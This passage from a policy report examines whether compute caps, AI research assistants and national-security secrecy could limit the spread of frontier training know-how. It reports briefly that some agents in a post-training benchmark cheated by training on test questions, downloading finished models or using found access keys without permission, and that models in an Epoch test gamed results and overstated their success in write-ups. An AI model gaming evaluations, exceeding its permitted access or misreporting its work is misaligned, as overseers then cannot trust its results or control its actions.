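A cap also has to keep working as methods improve. Ho's review for Epoch AI found estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by between 1.1-fold and 300-fold a year, including their error ranges. Ho's own guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The range is so wide partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy. Comparing GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were released a month apart, would imply an absurd 240-million-fold fall a year.

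Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dangerous ability currently takes 10²⁶. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will reach the cap after

log(100) / log(*g*) years

This is about six and a half years if *g* is 2, two years if it is 10, and 14 months if it is 50. Progress would probably be slower under the cap, because developers couldn't use improvements that work only in larger runs. They would also have less compute for experiments if the government limited chips as well as training runs.

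Small experiments would be much harder to stop. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably lies outside the leading developers, so inspectors would have to look well beyond a handful of companies. To prevent even half of the innovations on Barnett's list, inspectors would have to track individual eight-chip servers. Large trials, like the one that exposed Microsoft's mistake with its data mixture, need thousands of chips and are easier to find. But a government that can stop those trials can usually stop the final training run too, in which case it hardly matters whether the developer knows the recipe.

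## Whether AI assistants can supply the missing know-how

A developer that lacks experienced engineers can now give some of the work those engineers would do to an AI model. How much this helps depends on whether the work is writing training code, filling the gaps in a published paper, interpreting experiments or inventing methods. These take different abilities, and current models are much better at some than at others.

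### Writing training code

Agents can do most of the programming for a small research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent worked out that a system folder was missing and got them running again. People had to fix only one fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents.

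Older models were much worse at this. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao and colleagues tested them on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The models struggled to recreate improvements that people had already found, even with detailed hints.

Newer assistants also save more time than older ones. For the pilot experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the non-profit METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The experiment compared two assistants, so it doesn't show how much either one helped compared with working alone.

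All of this work was small-scale, so it doesn't show that an agent could find one damaged chip among 16,000 or work out why a large run has slowed down. Developers publish few complete records of such faults, so models have probably had little to learn from.

### Filling the gaps in papers

Li and colleagues built software that recreates the code behind research papers. They count a decision as tacit knowledge if a reader can't determine it from the paper alone but can with the help of related papers' code, feedback from running the program, and practices common to many similar projects.

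Their software uses all three. It copies or adapts code from related papers, and this code made up over 70% of the program in the two fields where they measured it. Then it runs the program, reads the error messages and scores, and makes repairs. It also consults a list of useful practices that it compiled while reproducing other papers.

Li and colleagues tested the software on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. They measured how far each copy's results were from the original's:

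gap = |original score − copy's score| / the larger of the two

If the original scores 80 and the copy scores 72, the gap is 10%. The average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.7% for the best earlier system and 66% for OpenHands, a general coding agent. All three used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the improvement came from the extra information and the way the software used it. The gaps behind the 10.04% average ranged from about 3% for long-term forecasting to 25% for anomaly detection.

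The table gives the average gap when they removed one part of the software at a time.

| Part removed | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Detailed comparison with related code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| List of common practices | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selection of relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Feedback from running the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Feedback mattered most, which fits the earlier argument that trial and error can often replace a teacher in AI. Once someone has written down a list of common practices, it is also easy to share with other developers' assistants. A list that the software compiled with one of Alibaba's open-weight models helped larger models too.

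Reproducing a frontier training run would be much harder. The models in this test were small enough to train repeatedly, whereas one attempt at a frontier model can take weeks on thousands of chips. The software also relied on related papers with public code, but the models most closely related to a leading closed model are its predecessors, whose code is usually secret. Finally, the software could compare its scores with the published ones and keep making repairs until the two were close.

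The definition also leaves out anything a reader couldn't recover even with all that help. A secret data mixture or a rubric bought from a vendor is therefore not tacit in this sense, and the 10% figure doesn't measure how well an agent could do without it. An outsider would have to find an equally effective substitute.

### Post-training a model

The later stages of training, often called *post-training*, are easier to test because an agent can start from a pretrained model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to improve it. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months later.

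One agent did better than a human team on a narrow task. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. But Google had to prepare its model for many uses, and the agent could concentrate on one test. The result is therefore better evidence that agents can make specialised tools, which a tool-only rule would allow, than that they can make general agents.

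Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that Google or another developer had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A newcomer who looked only at the final score might mistake one of these models for a success.

In a more ambitious case, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from what The Decoder calls a fairly underspecified prompt. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but that the models' 81-page system card doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does state that none of the models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol presumably used OpenAI's own training software and tests, which an outsider's assistant would not have.

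### Running and interpreting experiments

The largest public test of experimental skill also used the nanoGPT speedrun, but counted training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and develops open models, first let two agents work on it for two weeks on idle chips. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 got the model to the target error in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

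By August the best human claim was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a second test, in which 18 models started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. They had no internet access and knew only that a better method existed. Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of the gap it closed:

share closed = (3,290 − steps needed) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The table shows some of the results. Prime Intellect let promising runs continue for different lengths of time, so the scores after 24 hours are a fairer comparison.

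| Model | Weights | Closed after 24 hours | Closed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 24% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 16% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Open | 12% | 12% |

Most of the models had similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or because their own program had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful normalisation step because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after changing the recipe. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together.

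None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. They may have remembered some of their ideas from papers in their training data, but that doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a working recipe. A more serious limitation is that the speedrun model has just 124 million parameters, and Prime Intellect itself isn't confident that the methods would work in real training runs. Some speedrun methods have, including Muon, an earlier contribution that was used to train Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

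### Inventing methods

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen this method, each had 3,000 chip-hours to design one that beat an existing baseline.

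Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous count gives 35%, but Sol's method slowed training considerably, and part of the improvement came from repeating nearly identical runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 also repeated runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its method brought no improvement. In their write-ups, both models made their work look more original and more successful than it was, so someone would have to check it carefully, which a newcomer might not know how to do.

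A follow-up test matters more for judging the value of published recipes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the human paper, but they also failed to match its result. Astra got the best score with a partial version of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Like the physicists who tried to build a laser from written sources, these models had learned what to build but couldn't get it to work as well as its inventors had.

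The two AI-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also fared badly. The researchers who originally worked on the questions scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents received repeated feedback from another AI model that their drafts weren't good enough, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two is a very small sample, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

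Anthropic gives a more favourable account of AI's role in its own research. According to The Decoder, the company said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This is compatible with poor results on open questions, because much incremental work, like the speedrun, has a score to improve.

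These results are also going out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 has since used compute more efficiently than the human experts in *TasteVal*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. But an imitator only needs an assistant to get known methods to work, not to invent new ones.

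### What automated data work still needs

Better data accounted for most of the efficiency gain in Patel and Han's experiment, and improving data may be one of the easier parts of model training to automate. Their article on the Dwarkesh Podcast website cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind an automated researcher could find by testing.

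An agent still needs chips to run those tests. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for research agents, plans one in which an agent must try to improve the pretraining of models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Each attempt will need 18,432 H100-hours, or about $37,000 of computing at $2 an hour, even though the models will be far smaller than MAI-Thinking-1.

It also needs good text to choose from and tests that predict how the final model will perform. Microsoft's science-heavy mixture won in small trials but lost in a large one. An agent limited to small trials would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion faster. Greenblatt's argument is therefore strongest for a developer that already has plenty of chips and reliable tests but few people.

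### Who can get the help

The company behind a closed assistant can decide what the assistant will help with. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models. The limits covered pretraining pipelines, software for training across many chips, and chip design, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*. At first, Fable 5 gave worse help on such requests without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said that it avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

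Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic made the limits visible. Fortune (2026) reported that requests that triggered them would now go to the older Opus 4.8 and that users would be notified. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model couldn't use it for frontier development but everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

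The limits seem to leave much research open. Prime Intellect and Epoch AI both used Fable 5 to work on training methods, and Prime Intellect's test came after the limits took effect. For requests that the limits do affect, the speedrun results suggest a moderate loss. A user who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 can switch to the open-weight Kimi K3, which did better than Opus 4.8 on the speedrun.

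Government action can make a closed assistant unavailable. Later in June the American government required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by turning the model off worldwide, as Andrew Ng recounts in The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model had returned by 1 July with a new safeguard against the technique that prompted the order. Ng thinks such episodes will lead other countries to invest more in open alternatives.

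Nobody can turn off a model that people have already downloaded, but running one still takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, about the combined memory of eight B200 chips. A small company could afford that much hardware, but would need far more to pretrain a similar model.

Heavy use of assistants is expensive too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use over $7,000 worth of tokens a day at public prices. A small team with the same usage would spend over $35,000 per person in a five-day week. It can do useful work for less, as Kirgis and colleagues' $3,000 budget shows, but it won't get as much help as OpenAI's own staff.

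There is little direct evidence yet of small teams using AI help to train strong general models. Prime Intellect's first speedrun project is one of the closest cases. It used 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $2 each, an amount many small companies could afford. However, the project improved the training of a tiny model and didn't produce a competitive model.

The more immediate difficulty for a tool-only rule is that anyone who downloads Kimi K3 for help with training a general agent already has a general agent. Limits on closed assistants might slow a developer trying to build a better one, but they can't remove the downloaded copy.

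## Proposals to protect training secrets as national security information

Some former insiders and security researchers want the American government to help keep secret the training methods that leading AI developers haven't published. Nobody can take back methods already published or models already downloaded. The mildest proposals are for companies to improve their own security. Under stronger ones, the government would help vet staff and catch spies, require companies to get a licence before sharing know-how with foreigners, or classify training methods as it does weapons designs.

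### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for protecting training secrets in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimates that better algorithms improve compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year. On that trend, a country that kept all its discoveries secret would have a tenfold advantage after two years and a hundredfold advantage after four. Aschenbrenner guesses that export controls on chips raised China's computing costs only about threefold. If he is right, the United States was restricting chips at great expense while giving away algorithmic discoveries that were worth more.

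Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. But he thinks only dozens at each company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks companies would need their own government's help to resist a determined foreign government, because it can investigate staff thoroughly and threaten to imprison anyone who leaks. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in guarded government-style facilities.

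The tenfold figure requires a two-year lead, and Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. Most estimates now put open-weight and Chinese models three to ten months behind. On the same trend, a six-month lead gives a factor of only 1.8. Aschenbrenner could reply that leaks explain the short lead, but better security at OpenAI might not have delayed R1 much, because DeepSeek had its own working method for it.

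In *America’s Superintelligence Project*, a report for the company Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) go further and set out what the government would need for a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They interviewed over 100 specialists and concluded that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. They argue that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, so nobody can add them at the last moment. Companies also have little reason to slow down for security. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company expected at most a minor penalty for poor security, whereas it would lose the race if it fell behind.

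Many of these witnesses are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted, so readers can't check how successful spies have been. Harris and Harris also concede that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and that a national project would concentrate power and need strong oversight.

As written, neither proposal would do much to support a tool-only rule, because both aim to help the United States build superintelligence first. A government that wanted to prevent general agents would have to stop American companies from using the methods too.

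Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favours narrower measures. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) asked the government to share threat intelligence with companies and avoid delays in processing their employees' clearances. She also asked it to confirm that companies can cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law, and to consider removing legal obstacles to intensive vetting.

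Toner takes theft seriously, but she calls Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and warns against policies that assume they only copy. She notes that companies generally treat a model's parameters, not their training methods, as the most important thing to protect. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) reports that at an earlier hearing she called access to advanced chips the "biggest advantage" the United States has.

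Companies have started to act on some of these concerns, but the government has been slower. OpenAI has reportedly hired staff from the CIA to help defend against foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should take responsibility for the companies' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision.

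### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what protecting algorithmic insights would involve in practice. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts rated how easily attackers with different resources could obtain a company's insights and how well various defences would work. The researchers then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

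| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic protection for computers and networks |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Security training, and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a dishonest employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
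| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Isolated networks, access only in pairs or teams, travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | Cleared staff who work only in isolated, hardened facilities |

The main principle is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing knowledge so that each person has only the part they need. The team that filters web pages, for example, might never learn how a colleague's verifier scores answers. This is an informal habit at level 2, but at level 3 the company defines the compartments, keeps a list of who may access each one, and monitors what passes between them.

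At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company can reach only one of them. The rules also begin to affect employees' private lives. Employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit publications for review. They must also take holidays, partly because irregularities may come to light while they are away.

At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on protected insights, and some staff may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the ban on working across compartments to be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. They also think companies may need government help to reach levels 4 and 5, and that some facilities and clearances will take years to arrange.

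Model parameters are easier to guard than insights. A company can keep parameters on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, even at level 2 of RAND's earlier scheme for protecting them, but an insight may be in many places, including several people's memories. Stealing parameters gives the thief a finished model, while a thief with enough compute can use a stolen insight in many later models. A company that wants to keep its insights secret has to protect its parameters too, because they can reveal some of the methods behind them.

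The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, and that staff are an important source of leaks. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as shielded rooms. Most of those from the intelligence world thought these essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better placed to judge the threats than the damage to research.

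Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should protect, if any. Their definition of insights covers methods of cleaning and selecting data but not the data itself, so even level 5 might not protect text that a company buys from a vendor like Mercor.

### What American law can reach

The president's ordinary power to classify information doesn't cover most private research. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The order normally doesn't cover a method that a company develops with its own money for its own products. It can cover work done under a government contract, so a national project would give the government a legal way to classify training methods that it couldn't otherwise classify.

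The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" to include all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. The government treats this data as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The definition doesn't cover information about training language models, so Congress would need to pass a new law for the government to treat that information the same way.

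Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a private inventor to keep an invention secret for up to a year if publishing the patent application might harm national security, and it can renew the order. The inventor can ask for compensation. But the act depends on patent applications, and a company that keeps its training method as a trade secret has no reason to file one.

Existing export law could cover an unpublished training method. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or produce other goods or software. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. Commerce could add a training method to its control list, or send one company a letter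 requiring a licence to export it. Neither measure would restrict discussion of the method among American colleagues.

The export rules exempt published information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The controls therefore don't cover the public recipes for Olmo 3 and DAPO, and a company could generally remove a method from them by publishing it. The 2018 act also requires Commerce, when deciding whether to control an emerging technology, to consider whether other countries are developing it and whether the control would limit its spread.

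A 1979 court case suggests how hard it would be to stop the publication of training secrets that other people can work out for themselves. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its author had pieced the design together largely from public sources. The government gave up the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.

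The other case involved Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without the licence that export rules required. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that computer source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. The ruling is therefore not binding precedent, but if the government required a licence to publish training code, it would face the same argument. The government would have a better chance of stopping a company from privately teaching an unpublished method to a foreign customer.

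### Government action in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It mentions protecting intellectual property from theft but has no rules on training methods.

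The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law against a finished model, Fable 5. Its licence requirement for foreign nationals, which also covered the related Mythos 5, led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 worldwide. According to MLex's (2026) summary of Anthropic's account, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

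Commerce relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technology. It also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, although its letter covered foreigners from all countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, calls both main steps new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

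The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a customer who queries the model never sees its parameters, architecture or source code, so Anthropic may not have "released" any technology. Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. According to the essay, that argument would probably fail, because the rules don't count sharing a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

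A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

Commerce would probably have a stronger legal case for restricting unpublished training know-how than it had over Fable 5. Instructions for building a model fit the definition of technology much better than a chatbot's answers do, and explaining them to a foreign engineer clearly reveals them.

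So far US export controls have concentrated on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended them to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also formally repealed a Biden-era rule that was never enforced and would have controlled the export of some models' parameters.

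A newer dispute comes closer to classifying private research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China could steal it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that all three paused and that new rules could require security clearances and give the government a first look at findings.

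Such rules would cover mathematical results, not model training. But supporters of secrecy can take some encouragement from the episode, because the discussions stayed private for months even though several companies took part.

### Objections to secrecy

Valuable ideas can be easy to leak, and Toner says that an algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence. Aschenbrenner's example of trading firms, which manage to keep valuable secrets, is a fair reply for a company that wants to stay ahead. But a trading firm can profit from a secret that lasts only a few months, and a tool-only rule would need secrets to last longer than that.

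Strict rules would also affect many of the people who make the discoveries. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American developers are Chinese nationals, and treat this as a serious security risk. If companies dismissed these researchers, they would lose much of their talent and might send people with years of experience to rivals. Toner wants "a scalpel", meaning careful checks on individuals. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) similarly argue that companies can keep recruiting abroad if they vet people according to risk. By contrast, the Fable 5 order at first cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff along with everyone else.

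Compartments slow research down, but Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off working at 90% of its normal speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with no lead. A developer that works 10% more slowly loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If rivals' own research continues at the same pace, secrecy increases the lead only if it denies them more than 1.2 months of progress a year.

This seems achievable with moderate security. At level 5 the slowdown could be much larger, though RAND doesn't estimate it. If research ran at half speed, secrecy would have to delay rivals by over six months every year, which is about as long as their current lag. Aschenbrenner's comparison also assumes that without strict security rivals would get everything immediately, and the measured lags suggest they don't.

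Secrecy that protects training methods can also hide dangers. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Toner proposes separating information about dangers from information about methods. Companies could disclose test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how much AI research they have automated, without revealing a training recipe. They could show more sensitive material to the government or to auditors bound by confidentiality. This would work for most outside scrutiny, but a scientist trying to explain a model's behaviour may still need the training data, as those studying R1 found.

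American secrecy rules would have little effect on what foreign developers invent and publish. QK-Clip, GRPO and the 32-bit fix used in ScaleRL all came from Chinese companies. If American developers stopped publishing, Chinese developers would lose some ideas, but they could still exchange their own.

Supporters of secrecy reply that the benefits of even a short delay may outweigh the drawbacks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force a reckless race. The present lead is between these, so a few extra months could be valuable. They could also give governments time to negotiate limits or tighten chip controls.

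However, Level 5 facilities, which offer the strongest protection, can take years to build, and some of the insights they are meant to protect will be out of date within weeks. Aschenbrenner concludes that companies should start immediately, because a sudden crackdown later would disrupt research more. Even if they did, the facilities would mostly protect methods that nobody has invented yet.
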